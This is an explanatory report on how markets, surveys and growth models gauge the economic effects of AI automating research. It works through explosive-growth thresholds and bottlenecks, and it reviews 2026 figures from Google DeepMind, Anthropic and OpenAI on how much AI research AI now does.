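# How well markets and forecasters anticipate the economic effects of automated research

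## Research automation and the ways expectations about it can be measured

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do research, from writing code and running experiments to choosing which questions to study, with little human help. AI companies have gone furthest in their own laboratories. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI systems completed 26% of research and development (R&D) work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Some economic models predict that fully automating research would lead to explosive growth, meaning growth whose yearly rate itself keeps rising. It is harder to establish whether investors, forecasters and governments expect anything like this, because their expectations have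 to be inferred from bond prices, construction budgets, survey answers and speeches.

AI research can be automated to different degrees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. A laboratory might use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it might hand all four stages to teams of AI agents. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty narrower tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current systems can automate. A score of 5 on every task would not mean that human researchers had gone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "automatability" to mean the point at which AI can make technical improvements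 at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in research well after that point.

### AI research, other sciences and ordinary work

Automating AI research, other sciences and ordinary work would have different effects on the economy, but discussions often conflate the three.

AI research is unusual because it produces better AI systems, which can then be used to develop the next ones. Researchers can use improved software almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Better AI does not by itself raise economic output. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms and computing power determine what AI systems can do, and a separate relationship determines how much those abilities add to the economy. The model also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones.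 AI systems could become very good at optimising AI code while improving much more slowly at the tasks other businesses pay for.

In other sciences, more of the work is physical. The economist Benjamin F. Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If half the time in a drug project goes to laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the other half instantly, the project takes half as long, and a more capable AI would not shorten it further. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI made a rough check of how much laboratory work medical research involves. Of 14 tasks in an official description of medical scientists' jobs, it judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six, and for only one of the five most important.

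Epoch AI estimates that the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on the labour of researchers, and concludes that most of AI's economic value will come from automating everyday jobs. Trammell and Korinek, who review the theory, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating R&D would hasten the change but might not bring it about alone. Automating AI research could still speed up progress elsewhere. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, full automation of software research sets off explosive growth within six years with only 5% automation in other research sectors. Still, a person can without contradiction expect AI companies to automate their own research by 2028 and the economy to grow at its usual pace in 2030.

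### How research reaches GDP

Research raises output in steps. Someone finds a better design or method, firms adopt it, and the same workers and machines then produce more. Economists track this through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the basic model that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook sets out, output is

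Q = A × f(K, L),

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. TFP growth is whatever growth in output remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of costs. In 2025 the output of US private business outside farming grew by 2.6% and its combined inputs by 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Because TFP is a remainder, it also picks up better management and economies of scale.

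Formal research accounts for only part of productivity growth. Epoch AI estimates that private and public R&D together have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth since 1988, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. If that contribution rose in proportion to the pace of research, doubling the pace in every field would add 0.4 points to yearly growth, and a tenfold increase would add 3.6 points. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data may understate research's contribution, but even if research explained all TFP growth over the period, doubling its pace would add only about 0.8 points.

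The gains also take time. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, studied large and mostly unexpected changes in the research money that the US Congress gave to five federal agencies. When non-defence research funding increased, productivity began to rise significantly only after about eight years, and it was still higher at 15. They found no such gain for defence research. AI might remove some of that delay. For example, the number of new science and engineering doctorates rose only after seven or eight years, and an automated researcher needs no doctorate. But clinical trials, building new factories and reorganising firms would still take time. Many of the economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect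 measured productivity.

Whether a discovery raises the level of income or its rate of growth also matters. A method that makes the whole economy 10% more productive, and is adopted by firms over ten years, adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, but income stays 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. A lasting change in the growth rate compounds. At a yearly growth rate g, income after T years is (1 + g)^T times its starting level, so over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year doubles income and growth of 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten.

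| Yearly growth | Years to double | Income after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.45 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.68 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.18 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The upper rows cover most official and academic forecasts, and the lower ones are less far-fetched than they look. In the most extreme of three scenarios from Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The bottom row roughly matches what some economists call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes living standards as much as the Industrial Revolution did or threatens human survival.

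### Prices, spending, forecasts and public statements

Market prices reflect the beliefs of people who buy and sell assets, with more weight on those who have more money to invest. Investors who are wrong lose their own or their clients' money. For the economy as a whole, the most informative price is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In the Macro Musings interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin explains that people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future, or to be dead. When people save less, borrowers must pay a higher real interest rate.

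Investors call an expectation "priced in" when market prices already reflect it, weighted by how likely they think the event is and by how much they would value money if it happened. The second weight is easy to forget. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the price of an asset as

V = E[M × Y],

the expected value of its payment Y multiplied by M, the worth today of an extra dollar in each possible future. Take a contract that pays $100 only if AI makes everyone twice as rich, and suppose that investors put the chance of this at 10%. People who are twice as rich have less use for another dollar. With a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of two, which Andrews and Farboodi also use), they value it a quarter as much. Leaving aside any other discount for waiting, the contract sells for 0.10 × 0.25 × $100, or $2.50. An onlooker who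 took the price for a probability would conclude that investors saw a 2.5% chance. In a future where humanity is extinct, or so rich that money has no use, M is zero, and a contract that pays only in that future is worthless however likely the future is.

A safe bond pays a fixed sum, so its price depends only on M. A share price depends on both M and expected profits, so it can rise because investors expect a few companies to earn more, even if general prosperity does not increase.

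Capital expenditure (capex), which is what companies spend on long-lived assets, is evidence of what their managers expect. In this case the assets are mostly data centres and chips. A firm uses them for years after buying them, so a large budget is a commitment that loses money if demand disappoints. However, capex reflects expectations about the firm's own revenue, and most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. Managers could therefore expect automated science to do a great deal for the world and still see little reason to fund it. They could also overbuild for fear of losing ground to a rival. Individuals make a similar commitment when they move their careers into AI, as Halperin observes of people in San Francisco.

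Surveys and forecasting tournaments let researchers ask about exactly the quantity of interest. Researchers can also separate unconditional forecasts, which state what someone expects overall, from conditional ones, which state what they expect if a given scenario comes true. This distinguishes respondents who doubt that capable AI will arrive soon from those who expect it but think it will barely affect the economy. However, respondents lose little by being wrong. Karger and colleagues paid their experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations, but neither payment depended on accuracy. Some of the answers concern 2050 and cannot be checked for decades. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, at least have that record to protect.

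Public statements are the easiest way to express an expectation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as expecting an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Neither prediction covers the effect on GDP. Both men know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but they also lead organisations that compete for staff and computing power, and a bold prediction can help with that long before anyone can check it. Finance ministers and central bankers have a reason to be cautious instead, because talk of upheaval can unsettle markets.

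### What it means to underestimate

The question of underestimation goes back to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were "radically underestimating" how soon it would come. Deciding which explanation is right requires a benchmark to compare the market with. A group underestimates automated research if it gives a large effect a lower probability, or expects a smaller average effect, than a stated benchmark implies for the same quantity over the same years.

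An economic model can serve as the benchmark, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions. In the framework of Jones and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, while growth is 15% in the extreme one. A forecast of 3% growth is therefore about right under the first scenario and far too low under the second. Actual outcomes are a firmer benchmark, but they are known only later, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a boom comes, someone who gave it a 10% chance was not necessarily wrong. It takes many such forecasts to see whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A third benchmark is the view of a better-informed group, but it is hard to decide which group that is. Economists know more about how slowly economies absorb AI systems. Staff at AI companies know more about the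 systems themselves, but the people who expect the most from AI are also the most likely to go and work on it.

A forecast and any benchmark it is compared with must use the same statistic. Consider a forecaster who sees a 10% chance that the economy will grow by 10% a year and a 90% chance that it will grow by 2%. The median, the value with half the probability on either side, is 2%. The average is 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%. The median alone would not show that this forecaster takes the possibility of an AI boom seriously. It would also be 2% for a whole panel of such forecasters, or for a panel in which ninety members were certain of 2% and ten were certain of 10%. Asking for a range does not always reveal the possibility of a boom. If the forecaster saw only a 5% chance of one, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would all be 2%.

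Karger and colleagues asked explicitly for the 50th percentile. Many surveys ask only for a "best prediction", and according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), some people then report their average, others their median and others the most likely value. Over long periods, compounding on the fast path pulls the average up. If either growth rate lasted for 15 years, the forecaster's average for income at the end would be 1.63 times today's level, compared with 1.51 times under steady growth of 2.8%. Asset prices reflect an average over all the possible outcomes, with the weights for the value of money described above, while most surveys publish medians. Investors and survey respondents could therefore hold identical beliefs about automated research and still appear to disagree.

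## What growth models say automated research could do

Most economists who model automated research start from the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles I. Jones introduced in 1995. In this model, productivity grows because people find new ideas, and each idea is harder to find than the last. Growth therefore slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

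The simplest version has one equation. If A is productivity and R is research effort, then, in suitable units,

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × R^k.

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k measures how much faster research goes when more people do it. If k = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If k is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. Growth is steady only when the two terms on the right offset each other, which requires that

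growth rate of A = (k / b) × growth rate of R.

With k = 1 and b = 0.8, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year leads to productivity growth of 1.25% a year. If the workforce stopped growing when productivity was growing by 2% a year, productivity growth would fall to about 1.1% a year after 50 years.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI performs a share a of research tasks, that people perform the rest, and that A also measures how productive AI is at its share. If computing power and the number of human researchers L stay the same, research effort is

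R = A^a × L^(1 − a),

and the growth equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(ak − b) × a constant.

Each improvement in A now makes AI a better researcher, which speeds up the next improvement, but it also uses up an easy idea, which slows the next one down. Growth accelerates if ak is greater than b. With k = 1 and b = 0.8, growth accelerates only if AI does more than 80% of research tasks. Below that share, growth still fades, though more slowly than without AI.

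If the number of human researchers keeps rising, partial automation raises long-run growth. The steady growth rate is then k(1 − a)/(b − ak) times the growth rate of L.

| Share of research tasks AI performs | Long-run productivity growth if the number of human researchers rises by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 79% | 21% |
| 80% or more | no steady rate: growth accelerates |

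Automating the first 40% of tasks adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth, while going from 70% to 75% adds two points. Productivity statistics could therefore change very little for most of the way to the threshold, just as they would if automation were about to stall.

Above the threshold, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. In reality, a limit outside the equation, such as the supply of energy, would prevent this. If A initially grows at a rate g, the singularity is 1/((ak − b) × g) years away. With full automation (a = 1) and initial growth of 2% a year, it is 250 years away. AI software improves much faster than that. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so each year the same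 chips achieve about three times as much as the year before. At that initial rate, the singularity is less than five years away with full automation and 18 years away if AI does 85% of the tasks.

Feedback alone is not enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves, as when better chips ran better chip-design tools. In the equation's terms, the automated share was too small for the gains to outpace that difficulty.

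### Several kinds of research at once

The one-sector case leaves out how different kinds of research help each other. Davidson and colleagues model these links as an "innovation network." In the technological feedback loop, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software gives chip designers more automated help. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and research, which raise output again.

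A version with two sectors shows how the loops combine. Suppose that the amount of work AI can do equals software quality multiplied by chip performance, and write r for the ratio k/b in each sector. Leaving money aside, growth accelerates if

(automated share of software research × r for software) + (automated share of hardware research × r for hardware) > 1.

With only one sector, this reduces to the earlier condition. If r is 1.25 for software, as before, and 5 for hardware, automating 40% of software research contributes 0.5, which is below the threshold. Also automating 12% of hardware research adds 0.6, which brings the total to 1.1, above the threshold, although neither sector would have reached it alone.

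The economic loop makes the condition easier to meet, because automation in ordinary production also funds more AI. Growth is explosive in the full model when the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to research, which means that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Davidson and colleagues can check this using only workers' current share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each part of the economy.

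Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models. In their model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. They find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research.

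In the six-year simulation mentioned earlier, which ends in a singularity, AI does only 5% of the work outside software research. The two-sector condition shows why that 5% can matter. If r for software were 0.9, fully automating software research would contribute 0.9, and on its own this would leave progress to eventually slow. Automating 5% of hardware research, with r = 5, would add 0.25, bringing the total to 1.15, above the threshold of 1. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also warn that an economy barely over the threshold might take many decades to reach the point where output explodes.

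### The evidence for the parameters

The result depends heavily on r, which economists do not know well. Under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses similar ratios in its own condition for a software-driven explosion. For AI software, the numerator is the threefold yearly gain in efficiency. The denominator depends on what counts as research effort. If effort grew as fast as the world's stock of AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, r would be about 0.9, and fully automated software research would slow down on its own. If effort only doubled each year, r would be about 1.6 and progress would accelerate. This comparison is rough because the two trends cover different periods, but plausible denominators give values of r on both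 sides of the threshold.

Past data also come from years when AI companies were adding both people and chips. Full automation would break that pattern by adding an enormous number of automated researchers to a stock of chips that grows much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues say economists have yet to measure the return to research under such unbalanced conditions, or the acceleration condition for a model that includes economic feedback. Chan and colleagues expect that limits on computing power for experiments and on training data could slow progress.

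The automated share a is hard to measure for a different reason. The one-sector equation combines AI's efficiency and capability in A, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates them. Greater efficiency gives a laboratory more automated researchers for the same computing power, while greater capability lets AI take on research tasks it could not do before. A model without this distinction implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects that as implausible. Anthropic's 26% figure for its own R&D is one possible measure of a, but it counts finished work, whereas a weights tasks by their importance to research.

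### Bottlenecks

All the thresholds so far assume that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, as in the formula R = A^a × L^(1 − a). This form, called Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity at 0.5 for tasks across the economy, but they note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

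The difference is very large. Suppose that AI does 80% of research tasks and becomes 100 times as productive at them. Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort rises 40-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it rises to

1 / (0.8/100 + 0.2) = 4.8 times its old level.

If AI becomes a million times as productive, the first formula gives a 63,000-fold rise and the second gives a fivefold rise, which is its ceiling. The drug project described earlier had the same kind of limit. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, concludes from earlier theory that if the remaining human tasks are important enough, automating invention leads to ever faster growth only when the automation is complete.

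Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter and that their 13% figure leaves them out. They reply that the ceiling rises as AI does more tasks, from 5 when it does 80% of them to 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Growth can therefore still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, and the dispute is about how fast it will do so.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that speed from history. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they studied important sectors of the US economy and found that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. In their account, automation has raised incomes mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. One of their projections continues the pattern of automation in the private business sector, and the other follows the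 computer sector, where automation has been unusually fast. They warn that the numbers in their January 2026 draft will change.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* cites that work's projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects that little in the model is specific to AI and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Charles I. Jones speak on the subject, notes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blogger expects earlier automation to bring growth of at least 30% by then. Neither critic has data on how fast general-purpose AI takes over new tasks. Historical data on automation exist, but they mostly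 cover machines that engineers designed for one task at a time.

Models with bottlenecks can still produce very fast growth if enough of the economy can be automated. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulations with the organisation's GATE model reach growth above 20% once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do between 50% and 70% of them.

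### Moll and Imas on why double-digit growth is unlikely

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that economic theory permits explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they show that an extended version of the Solow model, the textbook account of saving and investment, produces it with ordinary-looking numbers. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears. In the simplest case, output is a fixed multiple of capital. An economy that produces $1 a year from each $1 of capital, invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year then grows by 20% a year without any new ideas.

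Moll and Imas are also very optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they doubt that it will raise GDP growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Even the baseline would double income in about 15 years. If the boom started late and growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, growth would have to average 6.1% a year over the next ten for income to double in the same time.

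They argue mainly that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Many jobs are messy, and companies often leave capable systems unused, so progress in software firms may be a poor guide to progress in hospitals or on building sites.

Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. This condition is less obvious than the others and may be the most important. Suppose that half of all spending goes to goods whose production improves by 30% a year, and half to goods whose production improves by 2%. The economy grows by 16%. But the first group becomes cheaper, and its share of spending shrinks if people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower prices. Once that share falls to a tenth, the economy grows by only 4.8%, even though production of those goods still improves by 30%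 a year. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, a task whose relative cost falls a hundredfold ends up with a tenth of its former share. Spending shifts to things that AI cannot supply in quantity, such as scarce physical inputs and services that people want from another person.

The next assumption is that someone will buy the extra output, and that firms will expect enough sales to invest in producing it. This may not hold if automation moves income away from the workers who would have spent it. Another assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents will not destroy much of the value that AI creates.

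The last assumption is that technology grows explosively because AI automates R&D, which is the subject of the models above. Explosive growth requires all five assumptions to hold, so Moll and Imas do not need to show that every one will fail. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 17%. The actual chance would be somewhat higher because the assumptions are linked, since AI that can automate research is also more likely to automate other work quickly. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI, so people could become better off than the growth figures suggest.

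Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already considered many of these objections. They give three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's: an AI workforce can expand along with the economy, it can expand very quickly, and a burst of automation would itself raise output sharply. They then assess nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find that none decisively rules out such growth. That conclusion is compatible with Moll and Imas's, because an outcome that no single argument rules out can still be improbable, especially within 15 years.

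### The bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026 Moll and another sceptic, Andrew Ho, bet on this disagreement with three people who expect faster growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. The baseline is a peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population count.

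Odds of four to one imply a probability of 20%, but as with asset prices, that figure needs adjusting for the value of money. In a boom of 15%, someone whose income rises with the economy, and who has the risk aversion coefficient of two used earlier, values an extra dollar about a quarter less, so they would break even on the bet at a probability of about 25%. If both sides reasoned this way, the fast-growth side must put the chance above 25% and the other side below it. MacAskill's case is different because, if he won, Moll would pay the winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or existential risk.

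An economist commenting in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) thought the disagreement was genuine and sided with Moll. But the bet will not test the 4% to 5% baseline, because Moll would win even if growth peaked at 14%, a far bigger boom than Moll and Imas consider reasonable. The fast-growth side would not win if it were right about AI but the boom came in 2035.

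### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In the scenarios mentioned earlier, Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute instead estimate what the US economy would look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the results in 2025 prices.

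| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI has an effect like that of the internet. In the substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI, and the economy grows at about twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, AI actually performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Total income from labour barely changes by 2030, even though GDP is about $11 trillion higher than it would be without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

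Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. The middle row is therefore not a central forecast, and an average of the three would be meaningless. One can still compare a person's beliefs with the scenarios. When the team put the median answers of 10,980 US adults into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

Automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, so almost all of the 32% gain in the extreme case comes from automating ordinary cognitive work. The research effect is small because physical tasks limit research in the model, and because a one-time increase in research effort raises the eventual level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate, so the benefits build up slowly. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and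 automation, so they call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound".

Anton Korinek also co-wrote the paper with the six-year singularity. The innovation network in that comparison contains feedback loops that can make growth explode, and the 13% threshold assumes that plentiful AI work can replace scarce human work. The Anthropic model, by contrast, omits those loops and assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so AI can do almost half of cognitive work without explosive growth. Yet Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model includes this self-improvement only by assuming that AI becomes very capable by 2030, and its equations do not determine whether that would happen.

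Other omissions could push the results either way. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030, and does not treat computing power separately from other capital. It also excludes business cycles, financial crises, political reactions and catastrophic risks. It has no shortfalls in demand, so the third of Moll and Imas's assumptions holds automatically. Moll was among the economists who commented on a draft. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

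## What automated research has done so far

How soon automated research could affect growth depends partly on how much research AI already does and how much it speeds research up. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all published figures on this from their own laboratories. Most of the figures measure how much code AI writes or how much each researcher gets done. Few measure how fast AI models improve, which matters most in the growth models.

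### How much of AI research AI does

AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. It also writes more than three-quarters of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that some parts of AI research were becoming automated while people remained involved. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures behind this conclusion in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI agents handled only 11.9% of code changes from start to finish in September, up from 7.5% in April, and the rest still needed human work. A person checks every change before release.

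Anthropic's figures vary just as widely with the definition. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A September update classed about 90% of research and development as "collaboration", where Claude does large pieces of work under close direction, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The 26% figure given earlier covers only work that Claude "leads", where it completes most of a task from a general instruction. That share was zero in February.

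In autumn 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The later system could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements.

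A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents still could not complete most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without help. Between March and October, the share of these tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% to 35%. For tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23% to 46%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

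People still make most research decisions. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and DeepMind's staff still pick research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs fail. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and tested Claude's judgement on them. A second Claude model, given the outcome of the work, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated Mythos Preview's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

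AI does much better when someone else has supplied the goal and a way to score progress. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

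Specialists disagree about whether AI will take over the remaining tasks as well. At a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), some experts expected full automation, while others expected an extension of existing research tools.

### How much faster AI research has become

The speed-up from AI looks smaller the closer the measure is to finished research. Anthropic has published a count of code and a staff survey. Its August 2026 risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), also includes the company's judgement of its overall research pace. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. Outside the big laboratories, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed open-source programmers working with and without late-2025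 AI tools.

| Measure | Source of the figure | Speed compared with before, or without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | Anthropic, 130 staff, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Overall pace of research | Anthropic, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Staff that teams would give up to keep their agents | OpenAI, 40% of headcount | Equivalent to about 1.7 times |
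| Time taken on programming tasks | METR, returning participants | About 1.2 times |
| Monthly gain on an index of model performance | Google DeepMind, since April 2026 | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Even if engineers wrote useful code eight times as fast, the rest of their work would limit how much faster they could finish a project. If coding used to take 40% of the time on a project, the project would take 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of its former time, so it would go about 1.5 times as fast. It would go twice as fast if coding used to take 57% of the time. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

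OpenAI researchers said they would accept losing 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents. This implies that six people with agents are worth about as much to a team as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The gain in research output is probably smaller, since larger teams duplicate some of their work. The same researchers would give up 30% of their computing power, which implies that agents make each unit of computing power about 1.4 times as productive. These are answers to a hypothetical question, but OpenAI is also paying for the agents. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days at that rate, although running its own models costs OpenAI less than the public price.

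METR's result is very uncertain. Programmers who had also taken part in its earlier study took 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from its experiment. It had earlier found that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable, which is one reason to discount the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

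Google DeepMind comes closest to measuring progress itself, with an index that combines 92 tests of model performance. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster, but a difference of this size over so few months could easily be chance. The company also questioned 12 senior managers and specialists, and concluded that there had been "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that DeepMind's report accompanied, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

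Six weeks later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He also credited it for the faster pace of development (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). But the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026).

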